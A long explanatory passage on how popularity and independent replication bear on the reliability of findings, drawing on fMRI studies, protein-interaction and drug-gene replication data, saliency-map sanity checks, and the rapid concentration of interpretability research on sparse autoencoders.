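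Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, doubted that every such study needs thousands of people. They defended studies that combine signals from many brain regions to predict a trait, instead of testing each region separately. Marek and colleagues had also found that combining signals works better. Their best prediction of a cognitive measure had a correlation of 0.39 with the true scores, compared with 0.16 for the best single connection. But the models looked much more accurate than they were when tested on the people whose data had been used to build them. The correlation averaged 0.46 in those people and 0.17 in new people. Results from this kind of study are therefore hard to trust unless the researchers have tested their model on new people.

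Better design can also reduce the number of people needed, as Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024) argue in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*. Marek and colleagues also recommend following the same people over time or measuring them before and after a treatment. Comparing people with themselves removes many of the differences that hide a small effect, but it changes the question. A study can show that a person's brain activity changes when their mood improves without showing that cheerful people have different brains from gloomy ones.

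The argument continued in 2026. *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* (2026) reports trouble reproducing an earlier link between personality and connections in the brain, but does not conclude that no link exists. It recommends caution when researchers test the whole brain at once, and suggests looking at one or a few summary measures instead. The case for very large samples still looks strong for studies that link a single region to a single trait. The sample size needed for predictions that combine many regions, or for studies that follow people over time, depends on the size of the effect.

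### What held up

Many fMRI findings, such as maps of the brain's visual areas, replicate well in small samples. To make such a map, researchers show a person a wedge that rotates slowly around the centre of a screen, and then a ring that expands outwards. Each voxel in the visual cortex responds when the pattern crosses a particular part of the person's view, so the timing of the response shows which part that is. Neighbouring voxels respond to neighbouring places in the view, and the order of those places reverses at the border between one visual area and the next. Researchers can draw these borders for one person in a single session.

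This works because the change in signal is large and the pattern goes round many times. Researchers also compare each voxel's response with its own response at other moments, so they don't need to know whether one person's brain differs slightly from another's. They could also check the maps against earlier evidence from brain injuries and recordings in animals.

Marek and colleagues found that averaging scans from about 25 people is enough to show how brain activity is typically organised in a group, and that repeated scans of one person can map that person's brain precisely. Nancy Kanwisher, known for identifying a brain region that responds strongly to faces, told Science News for *Trawling the brain* that "many of the published findings are unlikely to replicate". Laboratories around the world can find that face region in individual volunteers with the same kind of scanner used in the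 doubtful personality studies.

Hundreds of laboratories took up fMRI, which was some evidence that the scanner worked. Any of them could test it on the visual cortex, where they already knew roughly what to expect, and would have noticed if it failed. A laboratory that correlated brain activity with personality in 25 people had no known result to check against, and would have found a significant correlation almost as often when there was no relationship as when there was a weak one.

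## Protein interactions and drug effects: popularity measured against reliability

Unlike the brain-imaging laboratories that studied personality, molecular biologists now have a rough check for some of their claims. Automated experiments can test thousands of pairs of molecules, whether or not anyone finds them interesting. Several research teams have used these experiments to measure whether published claims are more or less reliable when more people work on them.

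### Ten teams and one positive result

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, predicted that findings become less reliable as more teams join a field. The prediction comes from a formula for the probability that a hypothesis is true when n teams have tested it and at least one has reported a positive result:

PPV = R(1 − βⁿ) / (R + 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ − Rβⁿ)

- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the probability that the hypothesis is true.
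- R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those the field tests.
- α is the probability that a study of a false hypothesis gives a positive result.
- β is the probability that a study of a true hypothesis misses the effect, so 1 − β is the study's statistical power.
- n is the number of teams. The formula assumes that they work independently, have equal power and report without bias.

If R = 0.1, α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, a field with 1,100 hypotheses has 100 true ones. When one team tests each hypothesis, 80 of the true ones and 50 of the false ones get a positive result, so a positive result is right 62% of the time. When ten teams test each hypothesis, almost all of the 100 true ones get at least one positive result, but so do 401 of the 1,000 false ones, because each has ten chances of a false positive. The PPV falls to 100 out of 501, or 20%. With fifty teams it would be just under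 10%, barely above the 9% of hypotheses that are true.

Adding teams doesn't make any single experiment less reliable. If the observer picks a team at random and its result is positive, the hypothesis is still 62% likely to be true. The lower figure applies when the observer knows only that at least one team got a positive result, which is likely with many teams even if the hypothesis is false.

Now suppose that all ten teams publish their results. Each positive multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.05 = 16, and each null result multiplies them by 0.2 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21. Five positives and five nulls make the hypothesis 98% likely, while four positives and six nulls leave it at 36%. The combined results will rarely be misleading, because ten teams get at least five positives more than 99% of the time if the hypothesis is true and about once in 16,000 times if it is false.

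The observer doesn't need to read the null results as long as she knows how many teams tried. If ten teams tried and all positive results become public, two announcements mean that there were eight nulls, and the odds in favour of the hypothesis are about 1 to 10,000. If she wrongly thinks that only those two teams tried, she will be 96% confident that the hypothesis is true.

In *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) extended the formula to hypotheses with several positive results. With the same values, a hypothesis with at least three positives from ten teams is 90% likely to be true, or 74% if the studies have only 20% power. These figures cover every outcome from three positives to ten, and at 80% power a true hypothesis usually produces about eight. If exactly three results were positive and the other seven were known to be null, the hypothesis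 would be less than 1% likely to be true. Moonesinghe and colleagues therefore say that replication has to come with full, non-selective reporting.

Publishing every result is not enough if researchers turn null results into positive ones, for example by trying several analyses. Ioannidis uses u for the share of would-be null results that researchers report as positive because of bias. If u is 0.1, a positive result multiplies the odds by only 5.7 instead of 16, while a null result still multiplies them by 0.21. Ioannidis expected competition to make positive results less reliable, since each team wants to publish its most impressive result before the others do. But he acknowledged that a popular field may attract larger studies and stricter standards.

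Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a comment also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, objected that Ioannidis's model makes almost every study look like weak evidence and that its argument is partly circular. Ioannidis (2007) replied, under the same title, that the equations work with any significance threshold, though many fields use 0.05. The threshold strongly affects the many-teams problem. With the threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ used in genome-wide studies, and the other values unchanged, a hypothesis with a single positive result among ten teams would be more than 99.99% likely to be true.

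### Popular proteins in yeast

Pfeiffer and Hoffmann (2009), in *Large-Scale Assessment of the Effect of Popularity on the Reliability of Research*, tested the prediction on statements that two yeast proteins interact. Software extracted more than 60,000 of these statements, covering more than 30,000 different interactions, from the titles and abstracts of papers. A smaller set of about 6,000 came from databases that experts had compiled by reading papers. Pfeiffer and Hoffmann measured a protein's popularity by how often it or its gene appeared in the literature.

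They compared the statements with four sets of results from high-throughput screens, which test nearly all possible pairs of proteins at once. Such screens probably make more errors than a careful small experiment, but no more about famous proteins than about obscure ones. Seventeen percent of the statements extracted by software were confirmed by at least one screen, compared with 46% of those collected by experts and less than 1% of random pairs.

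Pfeiffer and Hoffmann wanted to separate two ways popularity could do harm. Competition might make individual results less trustworthy, or many teams testing the same false ideas might produce more flukes. In the example of 1,100 hypotheses, ten honest teams produce 800 correct positive results and 500 incorrect ones. That means 62% of the positive results are correct, the same as with one team, even though only 20% of the different hypotheses with a positive result are true. So if individual statements become less reliable with popularity, extra flukes can't fully explain it.

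They fitted the equation

ln(w / (1 − w)) = a + b ln(PᵢPⱼ)

where w is the probability that a screen confirms the claim, Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the popularities of the two proteins, and a and b are numbers estimated from the data. A negative b means that claims about popular proteins fare worse. For individual statements from the software, b was −0.020. When they counted each different interaction once, however many papers mentioned it, b was −0.20. If both proteins are ten times as popular, the odds of confirmation therefore fall by about 9% for a statement and about 60% for an interaction. The expert-collected statements showed a larger drop than the software's, about 31%. Most of the damage seems to come from many teams testing many ideas, with a smaller contribution from less trustworthy individual results.

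Repeated reports of a particular interaction had the opposite effect. The screens confirmed 8% of interactions that appeared in the literature fewer than three times, and up to 40% of those that appeared more than 50 times. Fifty papers reporting the same interaction should therefore increase confidence in it, even though a new claim about a protein deserves more suspicion when hundreds of groups study that protein.

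The confirmation rate may drop for popular proteins because researchers who study them find real interactions that the screens miss. Sambourg and Thierry-Mieg (2010), in *New insights into protein-protein interaction data lead to increased estimates*, found that the known interactions of much-studied yeast proteins rest less often on yeast two-hybrid tests, one of the techniques behind the screens, and more often on complex experiments such as biochemical activity assays. Pfeiffer and Hoffmann had considered a similar possibility, that some interactions of popular proteins matter only under special conditions. They argued that confounding was unlikely because the drop appeared with each screening technique and in both sets of statements. But all the techniques could tend to miss the same kind of interaction, so their estimate that popularity cuts the confirmation rate by about half is probably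 too high as a measure of false claims.

### Separate teams and overlapping teams

Fifty papers that report the same interaction could come from fifty laboratories or from one laboratory and its former students. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) measured how much this affects replication. They took 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a human gene, from 3,363 papers in a toxicology database. They checked these against LINCS L1000, an automated programme that exposed many kinds of human cells to thousands of compounds and measured how their genes responded. A claim counted as replicated if L1000 showed a change in the same direction.

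Of the published claims about the direction of a drug's effect on a gene, 55.6% replicated, compared with about 50% expected from random guessing. Much of the shortfall arises because many drugs affect a gene differently in different cells or at different doses. For the 21,181 effects that were consistent across conditions, 60.4% of the claims replicated. The table shows how the replication rate changed with the number of supporting papers.

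| Support in the literature | Average number of supporting papers | Replication above chance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | about 1 | 19.0% | 16.9–21.2% |
| Moderate | about 2 | 16.2% | 9.8–22.9% |
| High | 3.3 | 34.5% | 20.2–50.3% |
| Very high | 6.9 | 45.5% | 21.8–74.2% |

These percentages are relative to chance, so the last row means that roughly 73% of its claims replicated. Claims supported by two papers did not replicate detectably more often than claims supported by one, but claims supported by three or more did. The 73% probably understates how many of the best-supported claims were right, because L1000 makes errors too. If L1000 gave the correct direction 75% of the time, even a set of entirely correct claims would replicate only 75% of the time.

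Danchev and colleagues then studied 2,493 claims that had support from more than one paper and a consistent effect in L1000. For each pair of papers supporting a claim, they divided the number of shared authors by the total number of distinct authors across the two papers. A claim's social independence is 1 minus the average of these fractions. They calculated the independence of methods and of cited references in the same way. They also measured centralisation, which is low when all authors wrote similar numbers of papers about the claim and high when one person was an author of most of them.

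All of these measures predicted replication. The odds of replicating were 6.3 times as high for claims with the most socially independent support as for claims with the least (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 9.8). The odds ratio was also 6.3 for independent methods and 5.5 for independent references. It was 0.36 for claims from the most centralised communities compared with the least. These measures overlap heavily, because people who write papers together also tend to share methods and reading. When Danchev and colleagues put them all into one model, centralisation and the amount of support accounted for most of the other measures' association with replication.

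According to the model, a claim supported by many papers from a centralised community was about as likely to replicate as one that had appeared in a single paper. Widely supported claims were about 45% more likely to replicate if a decentralised community had studied them.

Danchev's data also show why a team's agreement with itself is weak evidence. Two papers on the same claim agreed 98.9% of the time if they shared an author and 88.9% of the time if they did not. Goldman's test depends on how likely the second paper would have been to agree if the first had been wrong. Suppose that 30% of first papers are wrong and, to give agreement as much weight as possible, that every disagreement occurred in one of those cases. A second paper from an overlapping team would then still agree with a wrong first paper 96% of the time, so its agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is right by at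 most 1.04. Agreement from a separate team multiplies them by at most 1.6, so ten agreeing papers from an overlapping team might be weaker evidence than one from a separate team.

The study does not prove that centralisation causes errors. A prominent laboratory may attract collaborators to a claim that is hard to test, or outsiders who got a different answer may not have published it. In an exploratory analysis of 295 well-supported claims, claims first confirmed by overlapping groups of authors ended up with more centralised communities than claims first confirmed by separate groups. Danchev and colleagues suggest that outsiders then either stay away or do not report what they find. The study also leaves out the 89% of claims that only one paper supported, and it tests only the direction of an effect, not its size.

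Belikov, Rzhetsky and Evans (2020), in *Detecting signal from science*, reached a similar conclusion about claims that one gene regulates another. Claims were more likely to be correct if more separate communities had studied them, and less likely if one or a few communities had done most of the work. They could judge the direction of only 580 interactions in one dataset and 1,090 in another. Two of the three authors also worked on the 2019 study, and both papers used L1000, so by their own standard the 2020 paper supports the earlier one less strongly than a 
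separate team's work would have.

The two papers disagree about prestige. Belikov and colleagues found that elite journals and institutions did not predict correct claims, while the 2019 study found that results in prominent journals replicated somewhat better. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) gives some support to Belikov's view. It reports reanalyses of claims based on natural experiments, which are events such as a change in the law that affect some companies and not others. Claims with an author at a top-20 institution held up better, with a median test statistic 0.40 higher, but after adjustment for other characteristics the difference shrank to 0.15 and was no longer significant. Prestige may therefore add little to what an observer could learn from the study itself.

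Finance researchers also reuse the same natural experiments in many papers, which creates another version of the many-teams problem. The study cites Heath and colleagues, who showed that the significance threshold for a new finding should become stricter with the number of outcomes already tested on the same event.

### How biochemists choose what to study

These studies measure whether claims are right, but a crowd could also show which subjects are worth pursuing. *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues, 2015) examines this using a network drawn from millions of biomedical articles. Each point is a molecule, and a line joins two molecules if they appear in the same article. An article that joins two distant molecules represents a riskier project than one that joins two neighbours.

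Ball's *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation* explains that the team described researchers' choices with five parameters, such as how strongly they preferred molecules that already had many connections. The team then simulated other strategies and counted the experiments each one needed to uncover a given share of the known network. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) reports that the team tried thousands of strategies on a supercomputer.

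Real researchers needed more experiments than the efficient strategies did. They mostly explored near well-known molecules, and this preference grew stronger as fields matured, whereas the efficient strategies took more risks as the easy connections ran out. Publishing failed experiments also sped up discovery, because others could avoid repeating them. In a companion study, scientists were six times as likely to repeat a known connection as to look for a new one.

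Yeast researchers showed the same preference for familiar subjects. *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge* reports that the protein interactions they had discovered by 1995 involved 390 genes. If they had discovered the same number in random order, the interactions would have involved about 655 genes.

Ball points out that a new connection is a crude measure of discovery, since working out how a known drug acts can be very useful without adding one. The simulations also counted only connections that people had already found, so they are weak evidence about the value of searching elsewhere. Danchev and colleagues would want some repetition, provided that separate teams do it. The inefficiency comes from how unevenly researchers spread that repetition. According to Belikov and colleagues, the literature is more likely to contain the hundredth replication of a popular claim than the second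 replication of an unpopular one.

The number of researchers studying a molecule is therefore a poor guide to whether another should study it too. Rzhetsky told UChicago Medicine that concentrating on a small part of the network works in new fields, where many experiments succeed, but becomes inefficient in established ones. Interpretability is a young field, so concentration may have harmed it less than it harms biochemistry, at least at first.

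### Without an agreed test

All the studies of reliability needed an outside test, and interpretability researchers don't have one that they all accept. The yeast screens and L1000 were not especially accurate, but they were useful because their errors did not depend on which claims were popular. A test of interpretability methods could also be imperfect, as long as researchers applied it to popular and unpopular methods alike and did not design it around the most popular one. Artificial networks with known features nearly meet these conditions, though a method may behave differently in a real language model.

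Repeating the same procedure can't replace such a test. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) distinguishes results that others can obtain again with the same methods from results that also hold up under different ones. A finding can be repeated every time with the same methods and still be invalid. Ten groups that train SAEs with the same objective could all make the same mistake, as the height studies did with their shared estimates.

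Observers can measure how much studies overlap without knowing which claims are true. They can count shared authors, methods and references, as Danchev and colleagues did, and for SAEs they could also count shared models and training data. They would still have to guess how much to discount evidence from overlapping studies, because the odds ratios for drugs and genes may not apply to neural networks.

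The formula for many teams transfers less well. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* explains that the formula treats every hypothesis as either true or false. That suits a claim that a drug raises a gene's activity, but a method for studying language models can work well on one task and badly on another. An observer can therefore apply the formula only to narrower claims, such as that SAEs beat linear probes at detecting harmful requests, and needs to know how many groups tested the claim. Few groups had published negative results on such tasks before 2025, so an observer in 2024 could not have worked out that number from published papers.

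Independent failures can also mislead. A new technique may depend on practical knowledge that its inventors have never written down. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* gives the example of the TEA laser, which as of 1975 nobody had built without help from someone who had already built one. An outside team's failure to build one was therefore poor evidence that the design did not work. Similarly, a group that gets bad results from its first SAE may have found a weakness in the method or may have trained the SAE badly. The results are more informative if the group can first reproduce a known success.

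## Saliency maps: an earlier favourite of interpretability research

Interpretability researchers also lacked an agreed test in the years before sparse autoencoders. From about 2013 to 2020, one of their favourite tools was the saliency map, a picture showing which parts of an image mattered to a neural network's decision. For a photograph of a bird, the map makes each pixel brighter the more it affects the network's score for "bird". If the brightest pixels are on the beak, a researcher would naturally conclude that the network recognises birds by their beaks. In 2018 a team mostly from Google found that some popular methods of making these maps produced nearly the same map for a trained network as for one that had learned nothing.

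### Four ways to colour a pixel

Most of these methods start from the gradient, which is how much the score would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter. Software can compute it for every pixel at once in a backward pass, working back through the layers from the score to the image. The methods differ in how they use it:

- Plain gradients (2013) colour each pixel by its gradient. The maps tend to be noisy.
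- Guided backpropagation (2014) discards negative gradients at each layer during the backward pass. The maps are much sharper and look a little like line drawings.
- Grad-CAM (2016) uses the last convolutional layer, whose activations form a stack of small grids, each showing where some pattern appears in the image. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the score across that grid, adds the grids together and sets negative totals to zero. Stretched over the image, the result is a coarse blob.
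- Integrated gradients (2017) compares the image with a baseline image, often a black one. It averages each pixel's gradient over a series of images that fade from the baseline to the real image, then multiplies by the difference between the pixel's real and baseline values.

Suppose the score rises as one pixel brightens from black to half brightness, then stays flat. The gradient at full brightness is zero, even though the pixel accounts for the whole score. Integrated gradients attributes the whole score to the pixel, because it averages in the gradients from darker images, where brightening the pixel still raises the score.

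### Why they spread

Saliency maps were easy to produce. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) points out that a few backward passes are enough for a heatmap, and *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021) notes that Grad-CAM requires no retraining or changes to the network. Researchers could therefore produce heatmaps for almost any trained image classifier.

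Doctors were a natural audience for saliency maps because they wanted reasons for a computer's diagnosis. According to *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), many medical studies used the maps to justify predictions or to locate disease. *Explainable AI in Diagnostic Radiology for Neurological Disorders* reports that visual explanations were the most common kind in medical imaging from 2017 to 2020. Grad-CAM and its predecessor CAM were the leading techniques, and guided backpropagation was also popular.

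### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depended on what a network had learned. Their main example was Inception v3, a classifier trained on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet. The test works like this:

1. Make a saliency map of a photograph using the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and make the map again.
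3. Randomise the next block of layers as well, and continue down to the image. Inception v3 took 17 stages.
4. Compare each new map with the original, both by eye and with several numerical measures of similarity.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM produced clearly different maps as the weights became random. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, barely changed, even when the whole network was random.

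With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird was still visible after many stages, but the signs, which show whether a pixel raised or lowered the score, were scrambled almost immediately. The outline survived because the method multiplies the gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. If the baseline is black, that difference is the picture itself, and a picture multiplied by random noise still looks something like the picture.

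A network stores what it has learned in its weights. If a saliency map looks the same when the weights are random, it can't show what the network learned. As evidence about that, the map has a likelihood ratio of 1, like the agreement of Goldman's blind follower. At most, it reflects the photograph or the network's architecture, which randomising the weights doesn't change.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks to memorise shuffled training labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and a viewer could easily have mistaken the map for a sensible explanation.

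The surviving maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no network. The team showed why with a one-layer network that slides a small filter over the image. In this network, a pixel's gradient depends only on which of the filter's nearby positions are active. Neighbouring pixels in a uniform patch of sky have the same pattern of active positions, so they have the same gradient. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random.

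Guided backpropagation modifies the gradients during the backward pass. A later replication, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that all the tested methods that do not modify them responded to randomisation.

### Was the test fair to guided backpropagation?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task had confounded the result. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a correct map of a trained network should highlight the digit. A random network may also respond to the digit because nothing else is there. The two maps can therefore match even if the method is sound.

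They designed tasks in which a trained network should attend to different things than a random network would. In one task, each image paired an object from one group, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon, and the network had to name the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for the random one. Guided backpropagation also passed a test that used digits with extra shapes added.

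This shows that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. The result is less helpful for an ordinary photograph of one object, where the map would look much the same if the network had learned nothing. Yona and Greenfeld don't dispute that a useful method must depend on the model, but they worry that the test, done carefully, is too easy to pass to help much in choosing between methods.

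Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to how the test measures similarity. One common measure, the structural similarity index, depends partly on whether two maps vary together from pixel to pixel. Random static doesn't vary together with any other map, so a method that produced fresh static every time would get an excellent score. Plain gradients are noisy, which may have raised their scores.

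They also pointed out that randomising the top of a network leaves the lower layers intact. Regions with strong activations in those layers will probably still contribute most to the output, so a faithful map should keep some of its structure. In a separate test, they blurred the patches that each map ranked highest and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) both beat plain gradients and integrated gradients. LRP divides the network's output score among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. Several of the team had helped to invent LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome.

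The point about lower layers explains why a map might change only a little at first, but not why guided backpropagation's maps barely changed once every layer was random. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a pass-or-fail check but object to using it to rank the methods that pass.

The threshold for passing is also debatable. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight methods on chest X-rays, and passed a method if randomisation changed its map as much as switching to another patient's X-ray would. Guided backpropagation passed. This correction came partly from Adebayo, who had reported the original failure and co-wrote the 2020 paper.

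### What an attribution can't tell you

Randomisation can show that a map does not depend on the model, but a map that passes this test may still mislead. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a limit for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the credit it gives to all the features adds up to the model's output for the input minus its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the credit it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the others.

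To state the theorem, pick an input x, one feature (such as a pixel), a distance δ and a baseline. Let g₀ and g₁ be any two ways in which the output might respond as that feature moves by up to δ. The theorem assumes that:

- the feature can take every value in some interval that extends beyond δ on both sides, and the baseline has some chance of falling in the part of that interval more than δ away;
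- the possible models include every function that follows g₀ or g₁ within δ and is piecewise linear, with two pieces, everywhere else.

Then any rule that guesses between g₀ and g₁ using only a complete and linear attribution at x satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity here is the rule's lowest chance of correctly answering g₀ across all g₀ models, and sensitivity is defined the same way for g₁. Tossing a coin without looking at the model achieves equality, so no rule can be guaranteed to beat guessing.

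The proof constructs two models that behave differently near x but receive the same attribution. For example, with a single pixel as input, network A's score rises steadily from 0 when the pixel is black to 1 at its actual brightness. Network B's score also starts at 0, but it peaks at 1.5 before falling to 1 at the same brightness. Completeness requires both attributions to be 1, but brightening the pixel further raises A's score and lowers B's.

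The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove are reliable for small enough changes. It also concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on real trained networks. The team trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of changing a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. On the three image datasets, plain gradients were no better. But the team changed one pixel at a time, so these results are only weak evidence about whether a map highlights the right region of an image.

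Their alternative is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose someone wants to know whether changing ten pixels by 5% can shift the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the pixels do, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

### Where the methods stand

The most damaging recent result concerns a supposed success of LRP. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP on a classifier of horses and cars, and the map highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark was more common in one class, so LRP seemed to have revealed that the network was using it as a shortcut.

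In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation under controlled conditions. They trained some networks to tell cats from dogs using pictures in which 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark. For other networks, the watermark appeared on half of the dogs and half of the cats, or on no pictures at all. The networks in the first group learned the shortcut, and became less accurate when the watermark no longer helped to tell the animals apart.

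The team then made maps with five methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP. Pixels under a watermark typically received about twice the average importance, even in networks trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in that importance, while whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training explained 2% or 3%. Lapuschkin's map would therefore probably have highlighted the watermark whether or not the network relied on it.

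Clark and colleagues used one type of network and default settings, and they didn't test plain gradients or Grad-CAM, the method that matters most in practice. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 124 medical imaging studies from 2019 to 2024, found Grad-CAM and similar techniques in 78% of the work on CT scans and X-rays. *Brain Tumor Segmentation and Grading on MRI Using Deep Learning* counts Grad-CAM in 9 of 19 studies from 2026, and attributes its popularity to being simple and easy to add to any convolutional network.

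Some users now test their maps. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM passed a weight-randomisation check. Deleting pixels in Grad-CAM's ranked order also made the network's confidence fall about 2.6 times faster than deleting them at random. Random deletion is an easy baseline, though, because a map that only outlined the hand would probably beat it too.

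Arun and colleagues used a harder baseline for locating a collapsed lung. They averaged the outlines that experts had drawn on earlier X-rays and used the resulting map for every patient. This baseline scored 0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Grad-CAM's score was not significantly different. The best of the eight saliency methods scored 0.22, while a network trained specifically to outline collapsed lungs scored 0.40.

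Saliency maps can still help people in some settings. *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes a study in which eye doctors graded diabetic eye disease more accurately with integrated-gradients heatmaps than alone or with only the model's predictions. But with the model's assistance, they were less accurate for patients without the disease.

### Four years without a cheap test

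Adebayo and colleagues published their weight test about four years after guided backpropagation was introduced. The test needs only a trained network, random numbers and a few more backward passes, so computing requirements can't explain the delay. Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi had found related weaknesses in the methods in 2016, and *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018), by Weili Nie and colleagues, had analysed networks with random weights a few months before Adebayo's paper. But randomisation had not become a routine check despite years of adoption of the methods, although sparse autoencoder researchers later borrowed the idea.

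Most users had judged the maps by whether they looked right. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, explain that this was a poor check because gradient methods tend to emphasise edges, which also catch the human eye. A map will therefore probably match what the viewer expects, whatever the network is doing. The methods gave researchers "the answer we wanted to hear". In one study, the maps helped people predict a network's behaviour only slightly, and in another they didn't help at all.

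Some researchers were doing better evaluations. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of work on explainable AI from 2014 to 2020, found that 58% of papers had evaluated their method quantitatively, while 33% had offered only anecdotal evidence such as selected examples. If a method's pictures would look just as plausible with a random network, a thousand people adopting it because the pictures look plausible adds almost nothing to the case for it. Grad-CAM later passed the test, but its popularity beforehand was no better as evidence than guided backpropagation's.

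Some researchers still choose saliency methods by how their maps look. In *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification*, 21 specialists rated heatmaps by how well the highlighted areas matched the model's diagnosis. The researchers did state explicitly that these ratings measured clinical plausibility and did not directly show how the model worked.

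## Sparse autoencoders, 2022 to 2026: the concentration and the tests

Saliency maps were popular for about four years before researchers found problems with them using a randomisation test that needed little compute. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) spread faster, and negative results about them also came sooner. The first large comparison with simpler methods appeared about sixteen months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, but by then many interpretability researchers had spent a year or more on SAEs.

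### How the crowd formed

In September 2022, researchers at Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of artificial features into a smaller number of neurons and then rebuild the list. A network kept only the most important features when many were present at once, but it stored more features than it had neurons, in overlapping directions, when only a few were present at a time. This gave researchers a reason to look for a method that could separate the overlapping features.

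They settled on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which computer scientists had already trained on images by 2011. In 2022, Lee Sharkey and colleagues tried them on artificial data with known features. In autumn 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* and a paper by Hoagy Cunningham's team both reported that SAEs found interpretable features in small language models.

In May 2024 Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-4 in June. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of trained SAEs, in August, and another group released a similar set, Llama Scope, for one of Meta's models.

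Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made SAEs its main project by the spring. The update announcing this also describes the team's search for a simple network whose true features it would know in advance. The team tried Tracr, a tool that turns a written program into a working transformer, but ran into various difficulties. It also tried one of Anthropic's toy models, but found it too simple for learning much about language models. The team continued its work on SAEs knowing that it lacked a way to check whether they found the true features.

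Much of the field's effort went into designing better SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni and colleagues, lists eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, six of them within 14 weeks in the spring and summer of 2024. They differ mainly in how they keep most entries at zero. The original penalty also shrinks the entries that should be large, which most of the newer designs try to avoid. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry and sets anything below it to zero. BatchTopK keeps the largest entries across a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more entries than a simple one. Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones to keep broad concepts from splitting into narrow ones.

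### How large was it?

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of research agendas, gives rough staff numbers in full-time equivalents. Its "sparse coding" category covers SAEs and related methods. The table compares this category with five other interpretability agendas.

| Agenda | Estimated staff | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering (working out a model's algorithms) | 100–200 | 33 |
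| Sparse coding | 50–100 | 44 |
| Extracting knowledge that a model does not state | 20–40 | 9 |
| Lie and deception detectors | 10–50 | 11 |
| Comparing a model before and after further training | 10–30 | 9 |
| Causal abstractions (testing whether a model follows a proposed algorithm) | 10–30 | 3 |

Sparse coding accounts for 40% of the listed outputs and perhaps a quarter of the staff, though the staff estimates are so wide that its share could be anywhere from 13% to 40%. For funders, the review lists only "everyone, roughly".

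These numbers are weak evidence of how concentrated the field was. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and listed only "some outputs". The categories overlap, since people who reverse-engineer models often use SAEs. The survey also dates from 2025, after DeepMind had cut back, so it probably misses the peak. The 44 outputs include several criticisms of SAEs, among them the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, so the length of the list doesn't measure support for the method.

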